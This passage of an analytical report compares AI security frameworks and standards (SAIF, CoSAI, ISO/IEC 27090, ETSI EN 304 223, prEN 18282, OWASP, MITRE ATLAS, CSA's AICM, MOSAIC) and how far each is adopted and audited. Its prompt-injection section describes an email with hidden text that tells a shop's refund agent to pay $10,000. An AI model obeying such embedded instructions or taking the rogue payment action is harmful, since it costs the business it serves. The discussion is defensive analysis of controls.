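| First publication | SAIF, June 2023 | Launch post, 27 July 2026 |
| Coalition with competitors | CoSAI, 13 months later | On the same day |
| Transfer to a neutral host | Risk map data, 27 months after SAIF | The alliance itself, after 37 days |
| Rules for making decisions | A charter at CoSAI's launch and governance rules a month later | None on the alliance's website in September |
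| Text for the members to develop | A map with 15 risks and their controls | A draft procedure for reporting incidents |

NVIDIA could move quickly partly because it was giving up less than Google. The alliance was five weeks old, and its members could keep their own tools. They also wrote SAFE together from the start, so competitors didn't have to accept a text NVIDIA had finished without them. In that respect NVIDIA's approach may work better, but only if the group can turn the draft into a functioning exchange.

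### Two coalitions with many of the same members

Eight of CoSAI's 14 founders are also in the alliance: Amazon, Cisco, Cohere, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Wiz. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to CoSAI but not to the alliance. Palo Alto Networks, formerly a premier sponsor of CoSAI, now contributes tools to the alliance.

The two groups could help each other. CoSAI has a list of risks and controls but little evidence that anyone uses it, while the alliance has software and a plan for collecting evidence. For instance, CoSAI could link its control on agent permissions to Cedar and add a control to its map when SAFE finds a new kind of failure. Companies that belong to both groups could propose these changes.

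They could also divide the field. If half of a supplier's customers ask about CoSAI's map and the other half about SAFE's recommendations, the supplier has to answer both. The companies that sell the leading closed models would have a say in only one of the two.

So far the groups' work differs enough that the first outcome is possible. SAFE hasn't issued any recommendations that could conflict with CoSAI's controls. But there is little sign of coordination. NVIDIA's two announcements mention NIST, OWASP and OpenSSF, but not CoSAI, which NVIDIA helped found. The risk of division will grow if SAFE starts publishing controls under its own names and categories.

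### Results on the five tests

| Test | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|
| Neutral ownership | Mostly: the Linux Foundation hosts the alliance, but other organisations own many of the tools |
| Rivals' vote on the text | Unproven: competitors can draft and comment, but the alliance's website gives no voting rules |
| Use beyond the author's customers | Unproven: SAFE is a draft, and companies can use a member's tool without following any common standard |
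| Outside checking | No: anyone can inspect the open code, but nobody certifies the firms that use it |
| Requirement in contract or law | No known requirement |

In June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced a separate body, the Appia Foundation, to write criteria for testing and auditing AI systems. Once SAFE has made some recommendations, outside auditors may be able to use such criteria to check whether a firm has followed the recommendations.

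Unlike CoSAI, SAFE might also place a contractual requirement on its members, who would agree to report incidents and preserve evidence. But a company worried about its next incident could avoid this obligation by not joining.

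## Where the formal AI security standards got their text

CoSAI's board could ask OASIS to submit the CoSAI risk map to ISO, but ISO and the European standards bodies already have their own AI security texts. OWASP volunteers contributed much of the material for ISO/IEC 27090. ETSI EN 304 223 is based on a UK government code. One of the editors of prEN 18282, a draft for the EU's AI Act, founded the OWASP project that contributed to the ISO text. SAIF appears in this history only as one of 25 entries in ETSI's bibliography.

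### ISO/IEC 27090, from proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 27090 covers attacks specific to AI systems, such as data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. ISO and IEC took just over four years to produce it.

| Stage | What happens | ISO/IEC 27090 |
|---|---|---|
| Project start | Experts begin a working draft | 15 September 2022 |
| Committee draft | The committee's national members comment | Comments closed on 21 March 2024 |
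| Draft international standard | National bodies vote, and many invite public comments | April 2025, with comments in Germany until 9 July |
| Final draft | National bodies vote yes or no on a settled text | Reached on 12 March 2026 |
| Publication | ISO and IEC put the standard on sale | 14 October 2026 |

The first date comes from *Cybersecurity* (2025), a page by DIN, the German standards body, and the last comes from ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026).

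According to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a guide on the independent website ISO27001security, the standard covers at least a dozen threats. It spends about a page on each, describing the threat, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and reduce it. An annex links the attacks to stages in a system's life and to the parts they affect, roughly as Google's risk map does.

The committee narrowed the subject during drafting. In the 2024 committee draft, ISO/IEC promised guidance on "security threats and failures". By the final draft, it had changed "failures" to "compromises". The published text focuses on deliberate attacks and largely leaves out accidents and insiders.

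ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* attributes part of this narrowness to ISO's slow procedure, because the project began in the year ChatGPT appeared and the technology has changed greatly since then. Google published SAIF nine months after the ISO project started and extended it to agents before ISO reached a final draft. But ISO27001security also credits ISO with improving its standards in later editions, and the best of them have become very widely accepted.

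### How volunteers' text reached ISO

Rob van der Veer started OWASP's AI security and privacy guide in October 2022, a month after the ISO project began. A year later OWASP renamed it the AI Exchange. It is a free online reference on threats to AI and controls against them. OWASP's list of contributors has grown to 83 people from 25 countries. In its charter, OWASP describes the aim as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards".

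OWASP's *AI Security Overview* says the project contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and 50 to the AI Act standard. These are OWASP's own figures, and they don't show how much of the material ended up in the standards. The whole ISO draft of April 2025 had 46 pages, according to DIN Media's *Cybersecurity* (2025). Unless the pages differed greatly in size, the ISO committee must have condensed or dropped a good deal. Still, the threats in the published standard closely resemble those in the AI Exchange, and both concentrate on attacks specific to AI.

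OWASP's formal route into the process was a liaison with CEN and CENELEC. A liaison organisation can read a working group's documents, attend its meetings and propose text, but only the national bodies can vote. OWASP applied in January 2024, and the European countries approved the application after six weeks. The fee was about $700 a year for each working group, compared with the $70,000 that CoSAI's premier sponsors pay.

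OWASP's liaison with CEN/CENELEC came fairly late. The ISO committee draft had already closed for comments when van der Veer (2024), in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, told OWASP's directors that everything was in place. Until then, he wrote, OWASP's involvement had depended completely on his seat as a representative of the Netherlands in the European group on AI cybersecurity, which also worked with ISO on 27090. Some participants had questioned OWASP's status because it wasn't an official standards body. With a liaison, OWASP's text would no longer look like something "Rob and his team" had prepared.

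The licence probably also helped. OWASP gives up copyright in the AI Exchange and doesn't require credit, so a standards body can copy a paragraph, rewrite it and sell the result. CoSAI's map is free to copy too, but users must credit the source.

### The consultancy behind the AI Exchange

Van der Veer is now Chief AI Officer at Software Improvement Group, an Amsterdam firm that assesses the quality and security of software for companies and governments. The firm also supplied some of the project's early content. *Advancing AI Security Together*, its announcement of the AI Exchange, describes the project as using the firm's threat model and AI framework.

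One company's AI security framework may therefore have reached an ISO standard already, although the company was much smaller than Google and the framework lost the company's name. It is unclear how much of the original remains, because dozens of people rewrote and extended the AI Exchange before and after OWASP sent material to the committee.

Van der Veer also became co-editor of the AI Act's security standard. OWASP reports that the EU member states elected him to the post. At least one other person has worked on both projects. StandICT.eu, which supports European experts in standards work, lists Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug as a convenor in connection with the draft, and OWASP credits Seyerlein-Klug with matching the AI Exchange to other standards.

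This overlap makes the two standards less likely to contradict each other. For example, prEN 18282 takes its definition of data poisoning, slightly reworded, from the ISO draft. But agreement between the AI Exchange, the ISO standard and the European draft is weak evidence that their common list is complete, because much of the list comes from the same people.

Software Improvement Group advises clients on AI security, so it may gain from standards that its executive, van der Veer, helped to write. But his employer is public knowledge, and the AI Exchange is free to read and asks contributors in its rules to disclose their ties to any tool or article they cite.

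### ETSI's 13 principles

ETSI turned a UK government code of practice into a European standard within a year. The UK published the voluntary code, which covers AI cyber security, in January 2025 and proposed it as the basis for an international standard. ETSI issued its version as a technical specification in April, sent the text to the national standards bodies on 8 September, and adopted it as a European standard on 8 December after they voted.

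ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, has 13 principles in five phases.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
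| Deployment | 10. Inform and support users |
| Maintenance | 11. Issue updates and patches; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

The definition of end-users still contains wording from the UK document, referring to the expectations that "the voluntary Code" places on developers and others. The first four phases go back to the earlier *Guidelines for secure AI system development* of November 2023. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its US counterpart, CISA, led that work, and agencies from other countries signed it.

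The first nine principles and two of the later ones each begin with references to related documents. Counting these references gives a rough idea of which frameworks the drafters had in mind.

| Document | Principles that refer to it |
|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | 10 |
| UK and US agencies' guidelines | 7 |
| Presidio AI Framework, by the World Economic Forum and IBM | 7 |
| Cisco's Responsible AI Framework | 5 |
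| MITRE ATLAS | 5 |
| NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails | 4 |
| Google's SAIF implementation guide | 3 |
| Amazon's guide to adopting AI in its cloud | 2 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 1 |

ETSI cites the SAIF guide for awareness, risk management and testing, but gets its title slightly wrong ("Secure AI Approach Framework"). It does not cite CoSAI, partly because Google donated the risk map five months after ETSI published the first version, though ETSI could have added it before December.

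A reference does not prove copying, and ETSI states that none of these documents is necessary for conformance, so a firm can meet all 13 principles without using SAIF. Google's guide is a source for a formal standard, but a smaller one than the AI Exchange or IBM's joint framework.

The other two bibliographies are harder to consult. ISO27001security mentions an extensive list of references in ISO/IEC 27090, including documents from outside ISO, but doesn't specify whether SAIF is among them. DIN sells the draft of prEN 18282 from €149.80, and the free sample ends about 40 pages before the bibliography.

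### The draft for the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to protect them against attacks like data poisoning. The Act doesn't list the tests or controls that would be enough, and the EU leaves those details to harmonised standards.

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard.
2. Experts in a working group of their joint AI committee, JTC 21, write a draft.
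3. The national bodies collect comments from the public and vote on the draft.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the approved text.
5. The Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

The European Commission explains that the last step creates the presumption of conformity. Once prEN 18282 is cited, the maker of the recruitment software could point to it instead of building its own case that the software is secure enough. The maker could also ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but academics quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* doubt that many firms would, because the presumption is too useful to give up.

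The May 2026 draft of prEN 18282 is more detailed than ETSI's principles. For each main type of attack, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve the attack, and to control the damage. Separate clauses cover testing, acceptance criteria and documentation. The draft gives older attacks more space than newer ones, with about five pages on data and model poisoning and about one on threats to generative models such as chatbots.

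The draft has fallen behind schedule. Van der Veer (2025), in *OWASP's role in standardization*, told OWASP's directors that the working group had approved a version and that the Commission and EU countries began reviewing it on 7 February. He suggested publicity for the second week of March. The public enquiry didn't start until 15 months after that review began, running from 15 May to 15 July 2026 in Germany and closing a day earlier in Lithuania. In June, a standards catalogue gave 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date and listed the text as not yet harmonised. The text therefore remains a draft, without the presumption of conformity.

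The delay has become less pressing. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The EU has since postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

ETSI's EN 304 223 is a European standard, but following its 13 principles gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. This is because the Commission addressed its standards request to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI.

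### One requirement in three texts

Standards bodies use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, and the difference matters in an audit. A developer might train a model on public web pages and later learn that an attacker had planted poisoned documents on one of the sites. To find out whether the model is affected, the developer needs to know which pages it collected and when.

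| Text | What it contains on poisoned data | If the developer kept no records |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Information on the threat, its consequences, and how to detect and reduce it | The developer has ignored good advice |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers "shall document" how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it | The developer has failed a requirement |
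| prEN 18282 | Measures against poisoning, tests of resistance to it, and documentation of both | The developer must show that its other measures are adequate |

ETSI adds that the records "should" include each page's address and the date and time of collection, but it does not require these details. A developer could meet the requirement by recording only the names of the sites, and might then be unable to tell whether it had collected the poisoned version.

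The same distinction helps in judging the two online shops whose refund agents both counted as following SAIF. ETSI requires operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risk of those permissions. An agent with unlimited power to pay refunds would be hard to defend under that rule. ETSI only recommends that designers make oversight possible, but a firm that relies on oversight to control a risk "shall" verify and maintain technical measures that make it work. The shop whose manager reviews payments on Fridays would have to show some evidence that this stops bad refunds.

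Requirements worded with "shall" still leave some choice. ETSI lets operators consider cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" when they select controls. An auditor could fail an operator that had never analysed its risks, but would struggle to fail one that had analysed them and decided to tolerate a few large losses. Similarly, prEN 18282 lets a provider replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure, provided it justifies the substitute in the technical documentation.

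ETSI has published a companion specification, TS 104 216, on how to assess conformance. Under EN 304 223, a firm that works with an outside provider must also carry out due diligence and should make sure that the provider follows the standard. The refund shop could therefore ask its model supplier for evidence on each principle, which SAIF gave it no way to do.

### NIST's overlays and profile

NIST writes guidance for the United States. It consults widely, as it did on zero trust, and then makes its own decision on the text. Formal standards often draw on its documents. ETSI's bibliography includes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

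Two newer projects come closer to a list of controls. One is COSAiS (easily confused with CoSAI), a set of control overlays that NIST proposed in August 2025. An overlay adapts controls from NIST's general cybersecurity catalogue to a particular use. NIST planned five overlays, for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. They would partly supply the catalogue that Ee and colleagues could not find in 2023.

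The other project, the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and protecting against attackers who use AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. At that point both projects were drafts that nobody had to follow. The overlays could more easily become compulsory, because NIST is building them on a catalogue that US federal agencies already have to apply.

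### What open comment is worth

Formal bodies give outsiders more ways to object than a company does. ETUC notes that during a European enquiry, anyone in a member country can comment through the national body without joining it. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the countries have 12 weeks to vote and comment, and that the 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21 can also comment.

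These safeguards take time, and CEN and CENELEC have weakened some of them to move faster. In October 2025 they let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed AI drafts. They also allowed a standard that passes its enquiry to skip the final vote. The committee will then deal with the comments "in the next version", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If prEN 18282 takes this route, a flaw that someone reported in June 2026 could still be in the published standard the following January. CEN-CENELEC calls the measures exceptional and temporary.

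Many of the people who comment already have some connection to the text. OWASP credits 17 of its contributors, including employees of OpenAI, Capgemini and UBS, with reviewing the AI Act standard in the summer of 2026. Their review may well have improved the draft, but they were partly reviewing OWASP's own work.

ETSI's experience suggests that committees are slow mainly when they have to write the text. ETSI turned its specification into a European standard in eight months because the UK government had already consulted on the content. A company with a finished framework could offer the same head start, but it would have to write the framework as requirements, and SAIF contains almost none.

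### Who sits on the European committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else attends. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, instead searched LinkedIn and other sites for people who mentioned their work on the committee, and found 143.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
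|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55%. The method may overstate their share, since consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their standards work that civil servants mostly lack. The count also covers all of JTC 21, whose subjects range from bias to quality management, so it doesn't show who wrote the security draft.

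The number of participants matters more in the working groups, where experts speak for themselves and settle the wording by consensus, than in the national votes. A multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries supporting the same point and added, "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." The Observatory found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon, and at least one from Google.

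Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told the Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, and companies send in their internal policies. "Those who already have a policy can set the frame", he said. The closer the standard comes to a firm's existing practice, the less the firm has to change. By this account, Google would not need to persuade anyone to adopt SAIF by name. It could submit the parts it cared about for inclusion in a European standard, whose users would not know they came from SAIF.

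The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, partly agreed with the critics. He told the Observatory that many participants prefer best-practice standards to enforceable requirements. That would favour documents like SAIF and ISO/IEC 27090 over ones like ETSI's.

The Commission accepted that industry holds the majority but called this "a functional feature" of technical standards. It also argued that civil society has more experts here than in other areas of product safety, and European Commission (2025) named consumer, trade union and children's rights groups among those taking part. But when the Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it held no documents showing them.

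The Commission's stronger reply is that it can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all the drafts for the Act. But the Commission acknowledges that it may not interfere with the technical content once a standard meets its legal aims. It could reject a security standard that ignored data poisoning, for instance, but probably not one that chose the cheaper of two adequate defences.

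The Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* says the Commission's February 2026 reply clarified several points about its oversight, but important issues remained open.

### Results on the five tests

| Test | ISO/IEC 27090 | ETSI EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 |
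|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral ownership | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals' vote on the text | Indirectly, through national bodies | Indirectly, through national bodies | Indirectly, through national bodies |
| Use beyond the author's customers | Too early to tell | Unproven | Not yet published |
| Outside checking | No: it offers information and advice | Possible: ETSI has a specification for assessing conformance | Partly: most providers of high-risk systems may assess themselves |
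| Requirement in contract or law | No known requirement | No known requirement | Voluntary, but with a presumption of conformity once cited |

National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. This gives it official standing across Europe, but companies don't have to apply it.

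## Rival frameworks and how many organisations use them

A security team looking beyond the formal standards can choose from several free frameworks, including SAIF, the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, the OWASP Top 10 lists, MITRE ATLAS and one from Cisco. In April 2026 several publishers of such guidance agreed to coordinate it under the name MOSAIC. The figures they publish are mostly counts of readers and members, so it is hard to tell how many organisations have put any of these frameworks into practice.

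### The choice a security team faces

- Cisco's Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework classifies attacks on AI systems, along with harmful content, so that security teams can plan tests and defences. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), who work at Cisco, published it in December 2025 as *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*.
- The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is a catalogue of controls with a questionnaire, for firms that want to secure their AI and show customers what they have done. A working group at the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) wrote it in 2025, and Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, describes an update with 247 control objectives.
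- The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the most serious risks in software built on language models, so that developers know which to tackle first. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which also publishes a list for agents, credits hundreds of experts with the latest edition.
- MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base of what attackers do to AI systems, which defenders use to plan simulated attacks and recognise real ones. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains it with help from companies, 16 of which are thanked by Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*.
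- SAIF links risks to controls and to the parties that can apply them. Google wrote it.

These frameworks are only partly rivals. A bank could use ATLAS to plan a simulated attack, OWASP's list to decide what to fix first, and the AICM to answer its customers' questions. Five banks, including JPMorganChase and Lloyds, are among the companies that helped MITRE extend ATLAS. Having several frameworks becomes a problem when a supplier has organised its work around one and a customer asks about another.

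Although Cisco helps to lead CoSAI, it published its own framework three months after Google gave CoSAI its risk map. Cisco's framework lists 19 attackers' objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Cisco had a practical reason to publish separately, because its framework also includes 25 categories of harmful content, a subject outside CoSAI's fixed scope. CoSAI could not have taken over the whole framework even if Cisco had offered it.

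### Prompt injection in five frameworks

All five frameworks cover prompt injection, but they put it into different kinds of entry.

| Framework | Entry | Kind of entry | What a firm gets from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIF | Prompt injection | A risk that model makers and deployers share | Three controls: input validation, output validation, and adversarial training and testing |
| Cisco | AITech-1.1, Direct Prompt Injection | One of four main techniques for "Goal Hijacking" | A category for planning tests |
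| AICM | AIS-15 | A control | Something to put in place and report to customers |
| OWASP Top 10 | LLM01, Prompt Injection | The top-ranked risk | Advice on designing the system around the model |
| ATLAS | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | An attack technique | A description of how attackers use it |

In the online shop example, a customer hides text in an email telling the agent to refund $10,000. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Injection* gives the ATLAS definition, which distinguishes three forms. In a direct injection, the attacker gives the model the instructions. In an indirect injection, the model picks them up from another data source while doing its normal work. A triggered injection depends on a user's action or a system event.

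The shop's staff could classify the email as a direct injection, because the customer wrote to the agent, or as an indirect one, because the agent was reading the shop's post on its behalf. Cisco's entry for direct injection covers prompts that a user provides, so classifying the email under Cisco's framework also depends on whether the customer counts as a user. If the agent then pays the money, OWASP's third-ranked risk, "excessive agency", also applies, and Google would call the payment a rogue action. Two shops that lost money in the same way could easily file their losses under different headings.

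OWASP gives the most practical advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it tells developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. For the shop, that means enforcing a cap on refunds outside the model.

Cyber Security News reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents for the 2026 edition of its ranking, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. OWASP based about 75% of the ranking on practitioners' votes and about 25% on the incident data. Prompt injection came first, as it had in the two earlier editions, but on incident counts alone it would not have made the top ten. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible, and many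 injections also go unnoticed or unreported. But the low count is equally consistent with an exaggerated risk, and the votes can't settle the question because they reflect what practitioners already believe.

MITRE's ATLAS has influenced the wording of at least one other document. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security, has a page called *Prompt Injection* in its draft requirements for AI that describes the attack in nearly the same words as MITRE. A company could therefore follow a definition from ATLAS without having chosen ATLAS. Similarly, users of ISO/IEC 27090 may be following text that OWASP's volunteers supplied.

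### How the authors compare themselves with others

Chang and colleagues rate Cisco's framework and four alternatives on seven points, such as supply chains and content safety. The alternatives are ATLAS, OWASP, NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and a single column for "Industry". Cisco's framework gets "Yes" on all seven points, and none of the others gets more than one. This is unsurprising, because the seven points closely match what Cisco set out to cover. Some of the ratings are also out of date. Cisco gave ATLAS a "No" on agents and tools in December 2025, but by May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter had reported that ATLAS covered agents more widely and had added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques overall.

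CSA's comparison is more useful because it quantifies the overlap. CSA judged whether another framework covers each of the AICM's 247 controls fully, partly or not at all.

| Compared with the AICM | Fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, a German government catalogue for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI in an organisation | 145 | 97 | 5 |
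| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

The counts measure only what the other frameworks lack by the AICM's standard, not what the AICM lacks by theirs. If CSA added 50 controls on locking office doors, every other framework would have more gaps without having changed. A similar effect explains AIUC-1's result, since 97 of its 104 gaps concern matters such as physical security and staffing that it deliberately leaves to other standards. The remaining seven are real differences about AI, and Bregkou lists the control on prompt injection among them.

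CSA says these mappings cover all the major frameworks for governing AI. They cover neither SAIF nor the CoSAI map, although CSA has a seat on CoSAI's steering committee.

### MOSAIC and the OpenCRE index

MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) began on 21 April 2026 at an invitation-only forum near Washington. The OWASP AI Exchange convened it with the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. The other founders are NIST, CSA, CoSAI, the Center for Internet Security, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning and OWASP's GenAI Security Project. The SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) describes a practitioner who opens ten documents from respected bodies and finds ten definitions of "AI risk". Van der Veer, the AI Exchange's founder, said the group's job was to connect the existing frameworks, "not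 to build another framework".

According to MOSAIC, the founders agreed to keep all participants fully independent. No participant has to delete or rename an entry or accept a common text. MITRE is not a founder, and Google and Cisco are represented only through CoSAI.

The AI Exchange contributed a shared taxonomy built on OpenCRE, an open-source index of security requirements. OpenCRE works as a hub:

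1. The index has an entry for a topic, such as validating a program's input.
2. Someone links the relevant passage of each framework to that topic.
3. A reader who starts from any of those passages can follow the topic to all the others.

Eight organisations would need 28 crosswalks (8 × 7 ÷ 2) to match each of their texts directly to every other. If each linked its text to a shared hub instead, they would need eight sets of links, and a ninth organisation would add one set rather than eight crosswalks. MCP reduced the number of connectors between AI applications and data sources in the same way.

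A link in the index means that two passages concern the same topic, but they may not require the same thing. If someone linked CSA's control AIS-15, OWASP's risk LLM01 and MITRE's attack technique AML.T0051 to a single topic called "prompt injection", a developer could move between them in seconds. That would help with research, but a firm could study the attack without putting the control in place.

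MOSAIC has published little so far. A test version of the taxonomy was available when the group announced itself, and the group has since set up a website and a shared repository. In June, MOSAIC's *Roadmap* listed common definitions as work in progress and the identity of AI agents as the first topic to coordinate, with NIST as convener. It also set 1 August as the target for a charter, which the organisations would approve "in addition to the personal commitments already made". At that stage, the founders' employers had not yet formally agreed. It is unclear whether the group met the target date.

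The group's organiser described the possible outcomes in *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (van der Veer, 2026), a message to OWASP's directors. The worst case is a map of a few initiatives and some issues such as terminology, and the best is a thriving platform on which many organisations speak with "one voice". He also asked the directors to speed up approval of the repository because he didn't want another organisation to start an alternative, which would duplicate a project meant to reduce duplication.

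### Whether crosswalks remove the need for one winner

MOSAIC's members have kept building their own crosswalks. CSA published its five sets of mappings in July 2026. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) matched 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. Neither MOSAIC nor OpenCRE appears in its description. CoSAI also has its own crosswalk, so a team that wants to compare frameworks now has to choose which crosswalk to use.

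A good crosswalk makes it easier for a firm that has already picked a framework to deal with customers who picked another, but how much it helps depends on the two frameworks. By CSA's count, a firm that meets ISO/IEC 42001 has fully covered 145 of the AICM's controls and needs to look at the other 102. A firm that follows NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has fully covered only 18, so the crosswalk mostly gives it a list of remaining work.

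Some entries in one framework have no counterpart in another. OWASP's seventh risk, for example, is misinformation, which CoSAI's charter excludes. Links between frameworks also go out of date. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, and Cisco plans to revise its framework as threats change, so someone has to keep checking that the links are still correct. Without careful checking, there will be mistakes, as there are in CoSAI's crosswalk to NIST's framework.

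The larger limitation is that a crosswalk may not spare suppliers repeat audits. A shared list saves them effort when customers accept one audit against it. A crosswalk saves that effort only if a customer who follows framework B accepts an audit against framework A. A careful customer shouldn't accept one for entries that match only partly, because the missing part may be the one that matters. Crosswalks can therefore provide a common vocabulary even if no framework becomes the standard, but they are a poor substitute for common requirements.

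These mappings may also make such a set less likely. Once CSA, OWASP and CoSAI can each say that their text maps to everyone else's, none of them has to change its text or name. They probably all agreed to the mappings because the arrangement suits them and helps readers a little. A merger would help readers more, but several organisations would have to give up a document that brings them members, sponsors or sales.

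### From awareness to audited use

"Using" a framework can mean at least four things, and a firm can do the earlier ones without the later.

| Level | What it would mean at the online shop |
|---|---|
| Awareness | The security manager has heard of SAIF or downloaded OWASP's list |
| Reference | The shop's AI policy cites the document |
| Partial use | The shop has limited its agent's permissions, as the framework advises, but has skipped the tests |
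| Audited use | An outsider has checked that the shop has the controls and that they work |

Most published numbers belong at the first level. The OWASP GenAI Security Project counted more than 10,000 downloads of its 2026 list in the first 48 hours and over 30,000 LinkedIn followers, whom it calls members. These numbers are large for a security document, but following the project takes one click, and some downloads come from researchers, vendors and people who never open the file.

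Even specialists may treat a well-known framework as something to explore. In April 2026 the technology consultancy Thoughtworks rated ATLAS "Assess" in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). The rating means a tool is worth exploring, and it ranks below "Trial" and "Adopt". MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) dates the collection to October 2020, so it was more than five years old when Thoughtworks rated it.

Partial use can also mislead, because a firm that applies the easier half of a framework could truthfully report progress and remain just as exposed to its most serious threat. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a method in which an assessor inspects evidence such as configuration files and scan reports, and scores each control from 0 to 3. Fixed rules then convert the scores into a feasibility rating for each ATLAS attack. The researchers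 scored five open-source AI projects, then recalculated the results as though each had raised a selected set of controls to the top score. The overall risk score fell from 198 to 184 for one project, KServe, and from 324 to 266 for another. The risk from the worst attack didn't fall, because the controls against it were outside the selected set.

Huang and colleagues also explain why audited use is rare. Many assessments rely on checklists and written justifications, so two assessors can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. ATLAS provides names for attacks and defences but no procedure for deciding whether a firm has defended itself.

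CSA has gone furthest towards checking, through its STAR for AI programme, launched in October 2025. At Level 1, a firm answers the AICM's questionnaire, which now has 320 questions, and submits the answers to a public registry. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) says that Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk have made submissions. A submission is better evidence of use than a download because it contains specific claims that customers can hold the firm to, although those claims are self-reported.

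For Level 2, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an outside auditor and a passing score on the AICM questionnaire. The auditor examines how the firm manages its AI. An AI tool scores the questionnaire based on how well the firm has described its controls, and CSA says the criteria are completeness, clarity and maturity of governance. Bregkou describes Level 2 as "third-party audit certification", but by CSA's own mapping, ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers only 145 of the 247 AICM controls. A firm could reach Level 2 without any outsider testing whether its defences against prompt injection work.

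Few firms had reached even that level by early 2026. The security company Andesite AI became the third in the world to do so on 28 January, according to BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification*. The number was probably low partly because the programme was only about three months old.

### Why vendor surveys overstate the last level

Industry surveys often don't measure which frameworks organisations use. In SANS's 2026 workforce report, 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats. Chang and colleagues cite Cisco's own research, in which 29% of companies considered themselves fully equipped against AI threats. The number of organisations that follow SAIF or the CoSAI map is not established, and these figures can't be used to estimate it because neither shows which framework a company follows.

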